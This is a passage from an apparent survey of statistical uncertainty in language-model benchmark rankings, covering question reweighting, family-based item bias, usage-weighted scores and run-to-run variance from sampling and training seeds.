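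Whether the reported 10% exceeds what chance alone would produce depends on whether it is a range or a move in one direction. Ailem and colleagues call it a range, and their appendix plots the whole spread of each model's weighted scores around its equal-weight score. Chance alone would produce a range of about 12 or 13 points for a model with 50% accuracy and about 10 for one with 80%, so a 10-point range is no larger than expected. A 10-point move in one direction would be about seven standard deviations, which 100,000 draws would almost never produce.

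The formula also explains why the range is similar for every model within a benchmark. Ailem and colleagues noticed this pattern and take it to be a property of the benchmark. The standard deviation depends only on the number of questions and the model's accuracy, and it changes slowly with accuracy, from 1.44 points at 50% to 1.15 at 80%. The range is smaller for the news summaries, probably because their scores measure overlap in wording and vary less from item to item than right-or-wrong answers do.

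The reversal on ANLI has a similar explanation. If the top two models change places in half of the draws, their scores on the test are practically equal. Even a modest lead would often disappear. For example, if two models disagree on 20% of 1,200 questions and one leads by a point, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the order reverses in about 22% of the draws.

Random weights on 1,200 questions also average out, as they do on many small domains. If a fifth of the questions concern law, the total weight on law would stay between about 15% and 25% in 100,000 draws. Ailem and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a way to characterize performance over all possible weights.

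*Agent-Diff* (2026) explicitly uses the same random weights to compute error bars. It tests nine models as agents on 224 tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. The top model scores 88.1, with a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. The paper measures the effect of giving the agents documentation by applying a paired version of the method to the tasks run both with and without it.

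Rubin warned against using the procedure without considering whether its assumptions are reasonable. Here it assumes the questions are independent draws from a larger pool. If a benchmark's writers produced questions in related groups, the true sampling error could be larger than 1.4 points.

### Questions that favour some model families

Zheng and Yang select questions by a property called differential item functioning (DIF) in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, the study mentioned earlier for its chance baseline.

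DIF comes from the study of human tests. A question shows DIF when equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For instance, a maths problem about baseball might be easier for American students than for equally able British ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* explains that test designers examine such questions closely because they presume the questions measure something besides the intended ability.

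In Zheng and Yang's study, the groups are five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their data cover five benchmarks and between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each, with many variants of the same families. They identify a model's owner by the account name in its identifier. For question $i$ and model $m$, they describe the chance of a correct answer by

$$\log\frac{P_{im}}{1-P_{im}} = \eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f(m)}$$

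Here $\eta_{im}$ is the part that the model's general abilities predict, $b_i$ is how easy the question is, and $\delta_{i,f(m)}$ is the remaining advantage or disadvantage for the model's family. Zheng and Yang estimate the abilities along 8 to 128 dimensions without using the family labels. A question's DIF is the difference between its largest and smallest family effects.

The selection and scoring then work as follows:

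1. They divide the owners into two halves, so that no owner has models in both.
2. Using only the first half, they estimate the DIF of every question.
3. They sort the questions in each subject or task into up to four bands by easiness. Within each band they keep the half with the lowest DIF and roughly double its weight, so the band counts as much as before.
4. They score the models in the second half with these weights, then swap the halves and repeat.

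Separating the owners prevents a model's answers, or those of closely related models from the same account, from helping to choose the questions used to score it. Restoring the weight of each band keeps the mixture of subjects and difficulty the same, so a change in either cannot explain a reversal.

Halving a test still adds question sampling error, which by itself reverses the order of some nearly tied models. To measure this effect, Zheng and Yang draw 1,000 random subtests with the same number of questions from each band and the same restoring weights. The table compares reversals among near ties between models from different owners and families.

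| Benchmark | Near ties | Reversed by low-DIF questions | Reversed by random subtests (median) | Difference | Kendall's tau, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 points | 0.924 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 points | 0.915 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 points | 0.930 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 points | 0.948 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points | 0.900 |

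On the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF questions reversed the order of more nearly tied models than any of the 1,000 random subtests did. The overall rankings still agree closely with the originals, because the scores of most pairs of models are too far apart for their order to change.

On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, a third of near ties reverse. That is slightly more than on HellaSwag, but random subtests reverse just as many, which shows why the baseline is necessary. WinoGrande has only 1,267 questions, compared with 5,761 or more on the other benchmarks, so halving it probably adds more noise.

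The effect also appears when gaps wider than one point are included. When Zheng and Yang include all pairs up to five points apart on MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF questions reverse the order of 23.6% of pairs, compared with 4.5% for random subtests. On HellaSwag, the figures are 7.4% and 2.2%.

### How firm the result is

Several checks support the finding that the choice of questions matters beyond chance. The four benchmarks still show excess reversals when the random subtests also match the low-DIF questions in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The excess also remains in nine variations of the set of models, such as leaving out one family at a time. The DIF patterns recur across the two halves of the owners. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the questions with the highest DIF in one half are also among the highest in the other, compared with 20% by chance. WinoGrande's DIF pattern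 recurs too, so a repeatable family pattern doesn't always affect the ranking.

The size of the effect is less certain. Zheng and Yang repeated the analysis with a different method of estimating the models' abilities. The excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH, although it remained above chance on all four benchmarks. WinoGrande again showed no clear excess.

A low-DIF score is also no more accurate than the original. In one exploratory test, Zheng and Yang replaced each selected question with a partner from those they had left out. On MMLU, the replacements reversed the order of 43.0% of near ties, about as many as the low-DIF questions did. The full score is close to the average of the scores on these two halves of the test, so both halves can rarely reverse the same pair. The two halves must therefore order roughly 84% of the near ties differently, compared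 with about a third for two random halves. This is strong evidence that the order of near ties depends on which questions the test contains, but it gives no reason to prefer either half.

A comparison of 17 models by Luo and colleagues also shows that removing a pattern from scores does not necessarily bring them closer to the ones an evaluator wants. They scored the models by option letter, estimated how much each model gained or lost from questions with particular correct answers, and removed that part from its score. After this adjustment, the correlation between the models' ranking and the one from scoring the full text of the options fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

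### What the result does not establish about families

Part of the effect in Zheng and Yang's study does not depend on differences between model families. On the four affected benchmarks, the low-DIF questions reverse about 10 percentage points more near-tied pairs from the same family than random subtests do. For pairs from different families, this excess is 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Zheng and Yang added this comparison after their main analysis, so they treat it as a diagnostic rather than a confirmed result.

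Restricting the benchmarks to low-DIF questions raises every model family's average score on at least one benchmark and lowers it on at least one other. Gemma models, for example, score an average of 2.0 points higher on the low-DIF questions of MMLU than on the full benchmark, but 0.5 points lower on those of HellaSwag. The results therefore don't show that current benchmarks favour any particular family.

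They also do not explain the family differences. Zheng and Yang assign families by looking for words such as "llama" in a model's name, and models with the same label can share an architecture, training data or the habits of the people who modify them. A remaining family effect could also reflect a real skill that the ability estimates missed, and removing the question would then remove a useful measure of that skill. Zheng and Yang asked two language models to label the content of 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched ones, without telling them which were which. None of ten broad categories, including factual knowledge, wordplay and code, reliably distinguished the two groups.

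*RankLLM* (2026) tested 30 models on 35,550 questions and found only 246 (0.69%) on which a single model family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by the strength of the failing models. None of the 246 was among the 1,000 hardest questions. If the same is true of the models in Zheng and Yang's study, most of the family effects there are probably differences in degree across many questions, rather than a few questions that one family cannot answer.

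## Weights taken from how models are used

An organisation that already uses language models can measure its own mixture of domains. It can sort a sample of real requests into the test's domains, use each domain's share of the requests as its weight, and recompute every model's score from the existing answers. Random weights show how easily a ranking changes, but not which ranking an evaluator should act on. Hait found the same order on MMLU under three target mixtures, but he chose those mixtures himself rather than measuring anyone's use.

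Suppose a company samples 400 of its staff's requests and finds 60 about maths, 220 about code and 120 about law. Its target mixture is then 15% maths, 55% code and 30% law. With these weights, Model A from the first example scores 68.5 and Model B scores 69.8. B leads by 1.3 points, although A leads by 3.8 in the question-weighted average.

A different sample of 400 requests would give slightly different shares. This sampling variation adds a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points to the gap, calculated by dividing the weighted variance of the domain gaps by 400 and taking the square root. Sorting errors can matter more, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. If the sorter labels a tenth of the code requests as maths, B's lead appears to be only 0.6 points.

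### Post-stratification and importance weighting

Survey statisticians call this method post-stratification. A polling firm might find that graduates make up 60% of its respondents but only 40% of voters. It averages the answers of graduates and non-graduates separately, then combines the two averages with weights of 40% and 60%. Counting each graduate as 0.67 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.5 gives the same result.

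In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) applied the survey formula to benchmarks. They had language models rewrite test questions in different styles and discarded versions that had lost necessary information. Discarding these could have left too many easy questions, so they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and restored each group's original weight.

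Importance weighting extends the idea to requests that don't fall into named groups. Let $p_s(x)$ be how common a question $x$ is in the test, $p_t(x)$ how common it is in use, and $f(x)$ the model's score on it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_t[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(X)}{p_s(X)}\,f(X)\right]$$

With named domains, the ratio is the domain's share of requests divided by its share of test questions. Code makes up 55% of the company's requests and 20% of the test, so each code question counts 2.75 times. Each maths question counts 0.25 times and each law question counts 1.5 times. The weighted average is the same $S(w)$ as before, though such uneven weights increase its question sampling error.

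The formula holds only if the test includes every kind of request that users make. If a domain has requests but no test questions, the ratio is undefined and an evaluator can only give a range for the score, as with the earlier test that had no medical questions. A spreadsheet may show no warning, because it can still average the domains it has.

### Reweighting by hand-written rules

Comparing the full text of requests and test questions is rarely practical. Almost no request matches a test question word for word, so the ratio would be zero or undefined nearly everywhere. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, took their inspiration from polling and epidemiology and reduced each text to a few yes-or-no properties. The evaluator writes short rules, called slicing functions, that detect these properties, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method then works as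 follows:

1. The evaluator runs the slicing functions on a test set with known answers and on a sample from the target, which needs no answers.
2. Using half of the test set, the program estimates how much more or less common each combination of properties is in the target. If the evaluator knows how often a slicing function makes mistakes, the program can allow for them.
3. It applies these ratios as weights to the model's results on the other half of the test set.

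Chen and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers, using targets whose correct answers they knew. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. The alternatives are three standard ways of estimating importance weights from all of the data's features.

| Test set | Target | No reweighting | Best alternative | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces, 1% blurry | Photos of faces, 30% blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
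| Online comments | Comments that mention eight identity groups in other proportions | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs from one genre | Sentence pairs from many genres | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The classifier was right on 97.5% of sharp photos and 91% of blurry ones, so with 30% blurry photos its accuracy should be about 95.6%, which matches Chen and colleagues' first result. Reweighting worked well here because they changed only the share of blurry photos.

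In the third test, the two sets of sentences differed in many ways, and the slicing functions used only the classifier's predictions and its uncertainty. The average error fell by less than half. Even so, the estimates ranked eight classifiers correctly except for the order of the top three, whose true accuracies were within about a point of each other.

In a fourth test, the rules missed part of the change between the test set and the target. The target consisted of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In half of them, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, compared with 1.7% of similar pairs in the original test set. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of the target pairs into the test set and estimated accuracy on the rest. A single rule that detected reused words left an average error of 16.9 points, because it corrected for how common such pairs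 were but not for how often the second sentence followed from the first. Rules for negation, sentence structure and the classifier's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a program trained to tell the two sets apart reduced it to 0.6 points.

### Estimating the score from fewer graded answers

Sorting requests is cheap, but grading answers can require experts. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose grading a random subset of the answers and collecting cheap signals on all of them. The signals include scores from another language model acting as judge, comparisons with other models' answers, and the model's stated confidence. For a target mixture $Q$, the estimated score is

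$$\hat\Psi(Q) = \bar Y_L - \hat\beta^{\top}\big(\bar S_L - \bar S_T\big)$$

Here $\bar Y_L$ is the accuracy on the graded subset, $\bar S_L$ is the average of the signals on that subset, and $\bar S_T$ is their average on the whole test. All three averages use importance weights. The coefficient $\hat\beta$ measures how closely the signals track correctness.

For example, suppose a model's weighted accuracy on the graded questions is 72%, and a judge gives its answers an average score of 70 on those questions but 66 on the whole test. The graded questions were probably easier than the rest. If $\hat\beta$ is 0.5, the estimate falls by half of the 4-point difference, to 70%. If the judge scored every answer 10 points too high, both averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would stay the same.

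Zhang and colleagues tested a related estimator of how a model's accuracy varies with a property such as question difficulty or length. They used three models and 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, with 50, 100 or 200 graded answers at a time. On average, the estimator reduced squared error by a factor of 5.5 relative to using the graded answers alone, while the next-best method reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was much stronger than the models it judged, which probably helped.

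They derived the version for target mixtures mathematically but did not test it, and the figure of 5.5 doesn't carry over. In the experiments, they measured error against the model's accuracy on the full 500 questions. If the aim is to estimate accuracy on all the questions that could have been asked, their theory gives a gain of

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers with grades and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in weighted results that the signals explain. The gain cannot exceed $1/\pi$, which is 2.5 when 200 of 500 answers have grades. The theory also treats the importance weights as known, whereas a company would have to estimate them from its own requests.

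### Published usage shares

Evaluators without request logs can look at the figures AI companies publish. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests, such as making or analysing images, had grown to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, still behind practical guidance, writing and seeking information. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, which draws on an earlier study of ChatGPT use, gives those three categories shares of 29%, 24% and 24%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives them a combined share of 77% in June 2025 and computer programming a share of 4.2%.

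In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output. The figures cover its chat product and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, its programming tool.

For comparison, the last row of the table shows the composition of SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. The counts come from 500 questions that Xu and Wu (2026) drew at random in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*.

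| Source | Unit | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual accounts, 2025 | Messages | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24%, programming 4.2% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, 2026 | Conversations | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, code and technical work about a sixth |
| SuperGPQA sample | Questions | Science 36%, engineering 27%, medicine 11%, literature and arts 8%, law 1% |

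An evaluator can't use the usage shares directly as weights, because the usage categories describe what people want done and the test's domains are academic subjects. Some uses have no counterpart in the test. Nearly a quarter of ChatGPT messages concern writing, but SuperGPQA has no writing tasks, since it scores each answer against a single reference. A score meant to reflect ChatGPT use would be uncertain by 24 points from this gap alone, however the subjects were weighted.

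The two companies' figures also describe different uses. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while code and technical work made up about a sixth of Claude conversations, although the periods and definitions differ. OpenAI notes that its newest data, from September 2026, exclude company accounts and its programming tool Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use. A bank or a software company would get a poor target mixture from either set of figures.

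### Weights for one industry

An industry can instead base its weights on a description of its work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assigns 452 public benchmarks to 41 work activities from a US government catalogue of occupations, such as processing information or judging compliance with standards. It then assigns the activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments or customer management. The paper's rankings changed little under other weights.

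Within an activity, each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the top ten models' scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark that separates the best models well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.054. A specialised compliance test that few developers run would therefore count for little, even if it closely resembled a bank's work. The paper describes this as a limitation.

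By default, the score for an area of banking is the plain average over its activities. No step uses counts of real requests, but the formula allows unequal weights, so a bank could use its own usage shares as weights. The scores are also relative, with 60 meaning one standard deviation above the average model, so they don't show what percentage of requests a model would handle correctly.

The condition on coverage often fails in this scheme, where 17 of the 41 activities have no public benchmark. Some of these, such as operating vehicles, hardly matter for a language model, but others, such as negotiating and coaching staff, might matter. The paper keeps all 17 in its list to show the gaps, and recommends using the scores only to choose which models to test further.

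### What an average hides when a company switches models

Companies that use a model through its developer's API have to switch when the developer retires it. To measure what such a switch changes, Xu and Wu put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), asking each question 50 times. The questions came from SuperGPQA, a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH), and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

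A question counted as reliably worse if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was significant in a statistical test adjusted for the number of questions. Shuffling the two models' answers to each question produced no reliable changes in at least 95% of shuffles.

| Switch | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
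|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every switch reliably raised scores on some questions and lowered them on others, whichever way the average moved. Weighting scores by usage would reveal some of these losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the SuperGPQA average rose by 2.3 points, but the score on medical questions fell by 3.2. If the other subjects kept their proportions, the switch would lower the score for any user whose questions are more than about 49% medical. But the sample has only 57 medical questions, so a different selection might show no fall.

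When gains in a domain offset losses in the same domain, no choice of domain weights will reveal the losses. How much a loss matters can also depend on how a company uses the answers. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. Software that expects an exact format could stop working because of a change that a person reading the answers might not notice.

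Xu and Wu chose these tests partly because the models' answers to them varied. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 trial questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the models. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict how many of a company's own requests would get worse.

### Rankings for each prompt

Instead of averaging over domains, an evaluator can rank models separately for each kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with about 55,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They give model $i$ a utility that depends on the prompt's features $x$, and the difference in utility determines how often people prefer one model to another:

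$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^{\top}\beta_i, \qquad P(j \text{ beats } i \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j(x)-\theta_i(x))}}$$

In one analysis, $x$ is prompt length. Each model's utility is then a linear function of $x$, and two models swap ranks where their lines cross. The estimated ranking of five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, changed as prompts became longer.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also calculate which ranks are consistent with the data. They compute simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences in utility between models, and treat one model as better than another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. Each of the two models they plot has few possible ranks for short prompts and more for long ones. Beyond a certain prompt length, the data no longer support an order among several of the models.

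Such rankings suit a company that can send each request to a different model, but a company that has to choose one model still needs to know how common each kind of prompt is. The straight lines are also a strong assumption, because two of them can cross only once. If one model were better on both short and long prompts but worse on medium ones, this version of the method could not show it.

### Objections to usage weights

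Use changes over time, so a measured mixture can soon be out of date, and a sample from one week could misrepresent the year. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that non-work use of ChatGPT rose from about half of conversations in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude's chat product and Cowork rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May.

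In the example with 400 requests, moving 11 percentage points of weight from code to maths would erase B's lead, so a swing as large as Claude's weekend swing could reverse the choice. New features also change what people ask for in ways that past requests can't show. For example, the share of multimedia requests to ChatGPT grew after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026.

Usage shares also measure volume rather than importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results. The shares change depending on whether volume is counted in conversations or tokens. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the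 median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. Weighting by tokens would therefore raise the weight of app building relative to explanations at least fifteenfold.

If an evaluator can estimate the cost of a wrong answer in each domain, the weights can include it. The expected cost of errors per request is $\sum_k u_k c_k (1-s_k)$, where $u_k$ is the domain's share of usage, $c_k$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $s_k$ is accuracy as a fraction, so the weights should be proportional to $u_k c_k$. If a wrong answer in maths costs the company three times as much as one in code or law, the weights become 35% maths, 42% code and 23% law, and A leads by 0.8 points instead of trailing by 1.3. The estimated costs can matter as much as the usage shares, and they are usually harder to measure.

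Finally, real requests may differ from test questions in the same domain, and domain weights can't correct for this. Truong and colleagues rewrote questions on reading comprehension, common sense and data-science code in the styles of 1,200 imagined people who varied in age, education, native language and interests. They tested ten models and found that most of the styles lowered scores compared with standard English.

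Language models wrote these versions, so they may not resemble what real users would type. Some styles produced low scores on all ten models. Where a style lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the gap between two models changes less than their scores do, so the evaluator may still choose the right model while overestimating how well it will do.

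## How far scores move when a run is repeated

At the company's target mixture, Model B led Model A by 1.3 points. That lead comes from one set of questions, one set of answers and one trained version of each model, and chance affects all three. Other questions from the same domains would give slightly different scores, a variation called question sampling error. Most models also generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Retraining a model with a new seed would also produce a slightly different model.

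Each kind of repetition measures some of this variation and misses the rest.

| What the evaluator repeats | What the spread measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The answers: same model, same questions, new seed | Randomness of answering | Questions and training |
| The training: same recipe, same questions, new seed | Randomness of training, plus answering if the model answers at random | Questions |
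| The test: same model, new questions from the same domains | Question sampling, plus answering | Training |

Writing a new test is expensive, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap or the standard error formula to estimate question sampling error from the existing questions.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the answers. Let $A(x,\epsilon)$ be a model's score on question $x$ with answering seed $\epsilon$. Then

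$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big)$$

The first term on the right, which Wang calls data noise, measures how much the model's average score differs from question to question. It produces question sampling error. The second term, prediction noise, measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ. Dividing each term by the number of questions gives its contribution to the squared standard error of the test score.

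Suppose two models each score 50% on a test of 100 questions. The first has an even chance of solving each question, so its score varies only because its answers change between runs. The second always solves the same 50 questions and fails the other 50, so its score varies only with the choice of questions. Both scores have a standard error of 5 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the first model's standard error to 1.6 points but leaves the second's at 5. The second model's score looks exact because it is the same in every run.

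The same split applies to the gap between two models, with $A-B$ in place of $A$. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the question part cancels. In more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models, Wang found that the answering part of the gap's uncertainty was usually larger than the question part. On 500 competition maths problems, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the answering part. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the answering part. Averaging 36 answers per question would cut the standard error in that comparison by about three quarters.

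Scores vary partly because a model's answers change between runs and partly because of which questions the test includes. Which source is larger depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, changes in the answers contributed more variation at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions contributed more at 0.2, but the total variation was similar. So lowering the temperature makes repeated scores agree more closely without making a comparison between models much more certain.

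Wang also gives a more accurate way to measure the variation that comes from answering. Many researchers run a test a few times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang instead calculates the variance of the answers to each question and then averages over the questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times that of Wang's estimate. Wang's method requires the answers to different questions to be independent, so it doesn't work for training seeds, where a new seed changes the whole model and can shift its answers to many questions at once.

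### Repeating the answers

Scores on very small tests can change a great deal between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters the same maths tests 20 times, changing only the seed. One of the tests has 30 problems and another has 40, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

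The reported standard deviations between runs are 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because a score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, the gains from several new training methods on the 30-problem test were no larger than the spread between runs of the starting model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests like these. Ten runs divide the part of the standard error that comes from variation in the model's answers by about 3.2, but they don't reduce the part that comes from having only 30 problems. They also found differences that new seeds alone would not reveal. One model's score on the 30-problem test varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, and changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points.

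Scores on larger tests vary much less between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of six Arabic-focused models, ran each model three times per benchmark with the same prompts and settings. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point. The table compares three of the benchmarks. Its last column is the usual standard error of an accuracy score, calculated from the models' average accuracy, so it includes variation from both the sampling of questions and the models' answers. The question counts predate an audit that removed some flawed questions.

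| Benchmark | Questions | Average standard deviation over three runs | Standard error of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR-Ar (long documents) | 100 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| ArabicMMLU | 14,455 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two studies' results differ mostly because their tests had different numbers of questions. Squaring the figures in the table suggests that variation in a model's answers between runs accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the variance on these benchmarks. The spread over three runs therefore understates the full uncertainty, even on the largest test.

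### Repeating the training

A new training seed can change a score by more than the training method under study does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 questions in maths, common sense and logic. They compared scores after training on several different datasets, then trained one version three times, changing only the seed. The model always picked the most likely next word, so almost all the variation between the three runs should come from training.

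The table includes an average for maths and common sense, calculated on the assumption that the overall score weights the three domains equally.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic | Maths and common sense | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 86.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 85.3 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 87.6 | 3% |

The overall scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7, which is larger than any effect of data or training method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. They withdrew five conclusions as a result.

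Most of the drop in the second run came from the logic test. In another comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. A shift like this affects hundreds of questions at once, so a longer logic test would not average it out.

Log loss on large amounts of text is usually much steadier than benchmark accuracy. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested 16 combinations of five changes to the design and training of a small language model, with two seeds each, and measured log loss on about 10 million tokens. Log loss had a standard deviation of 0.0036 across runs that differed only in seed. Adding expert layers, where each token uses only part of the network, lowered log loss by an average of 0.098, about 27 times that standard deviation.

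Repeating the runs also confirmed some smaller effects. With one seed per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the effects themselves, with a method that relies on most changes having no effect. Most of them had one, so the estimate was about six times too high, and only three of the five changes stood out from it. The second seed showed that a fourth change, extra normalization, also had a real effect (0.019), as did several interactions between changes.

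Holding one source of randomness in training constant removes little of the variation between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the log loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both its starting values and the order of its training data varied. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting values varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five runs.

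*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in benchmark accuracy for 1.3-billion-parameter models. Most scores varied widely across seeds even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag was relatively stable. Wang also found HellaSwag steady. Pairs of runs that differed only in seed had significantly different scores on it less often than chance would predict, but more often than chance on a test of factual questions.

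### Which source is largest

In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) call question sampling the dominant source of uncertainty, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training variation is about twice as large. The findings are compatible because the two groups repeated different things.

*VANTAGE-Bench* tests how well models interpret images and video, much of it from fixed cameras. Bhat and colleagues ran one trained model on it three times at a temperature of 0, which leaves almost no randomness in the model's answers. Their runs also include no variation from training because they never retrained the model, whereas Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained theirs for each run.

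Researchers often compare the standard deviation between runs with a 95% interval for question sampling, but half the width of such an interval is about 1.96 standard errors. The table therefore puts both in the same units, assuming that the ±3.4 points Kirouane and Petrocheilos give for question sampling is a 95% interval. It also includes *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of Latin that measures how often a model's first search result is the right sentence.

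| Study and task | Repeated | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from question sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues, checking events in video | Answers | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Bhat and colleagues, questions about video | Answers | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis*, finding sentences | Training | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, reasoning in Greek | Training | 4.4 | 1.7 |

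The Latin paper describes the two sources of variation as comparable because it compares the standard deviation with the half-width. In common units, training variation is more than twice as large there too, although both training figures are based on only three runs.

Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore variation from training, because they will use those exact models. They only need to account for variation from the questions and answers. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs to account for all three, since anyone who adopts the method will train a new model.

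Even in comparisons of training methods, question sampling can cause more variation in scores than repeating the training does. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained models with 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and repeated the training for five of the tokenizers with different random seeds. On a grammar test in 24 languages, variation between seeds was smaller than question sampling error in 16 languages.

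Scores differed more between tokenizers than between seeds in 21 of the 24 languages. When Meister and colleagues instead measured how well the models predicted text, this was true in all 31 training languages. Their estimates of seed variation are rough, however, because only five tokenizers had repeated runs.

Adding questions to a test reduces question sampling error but does not necessarily reduce training variation. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found this with a speech transcription model. They enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 and measured the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates of the accent groups. The sampling interval for this ratio became nine times narrower, but its standard deviation across training seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

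### The signal-to-noise ratio

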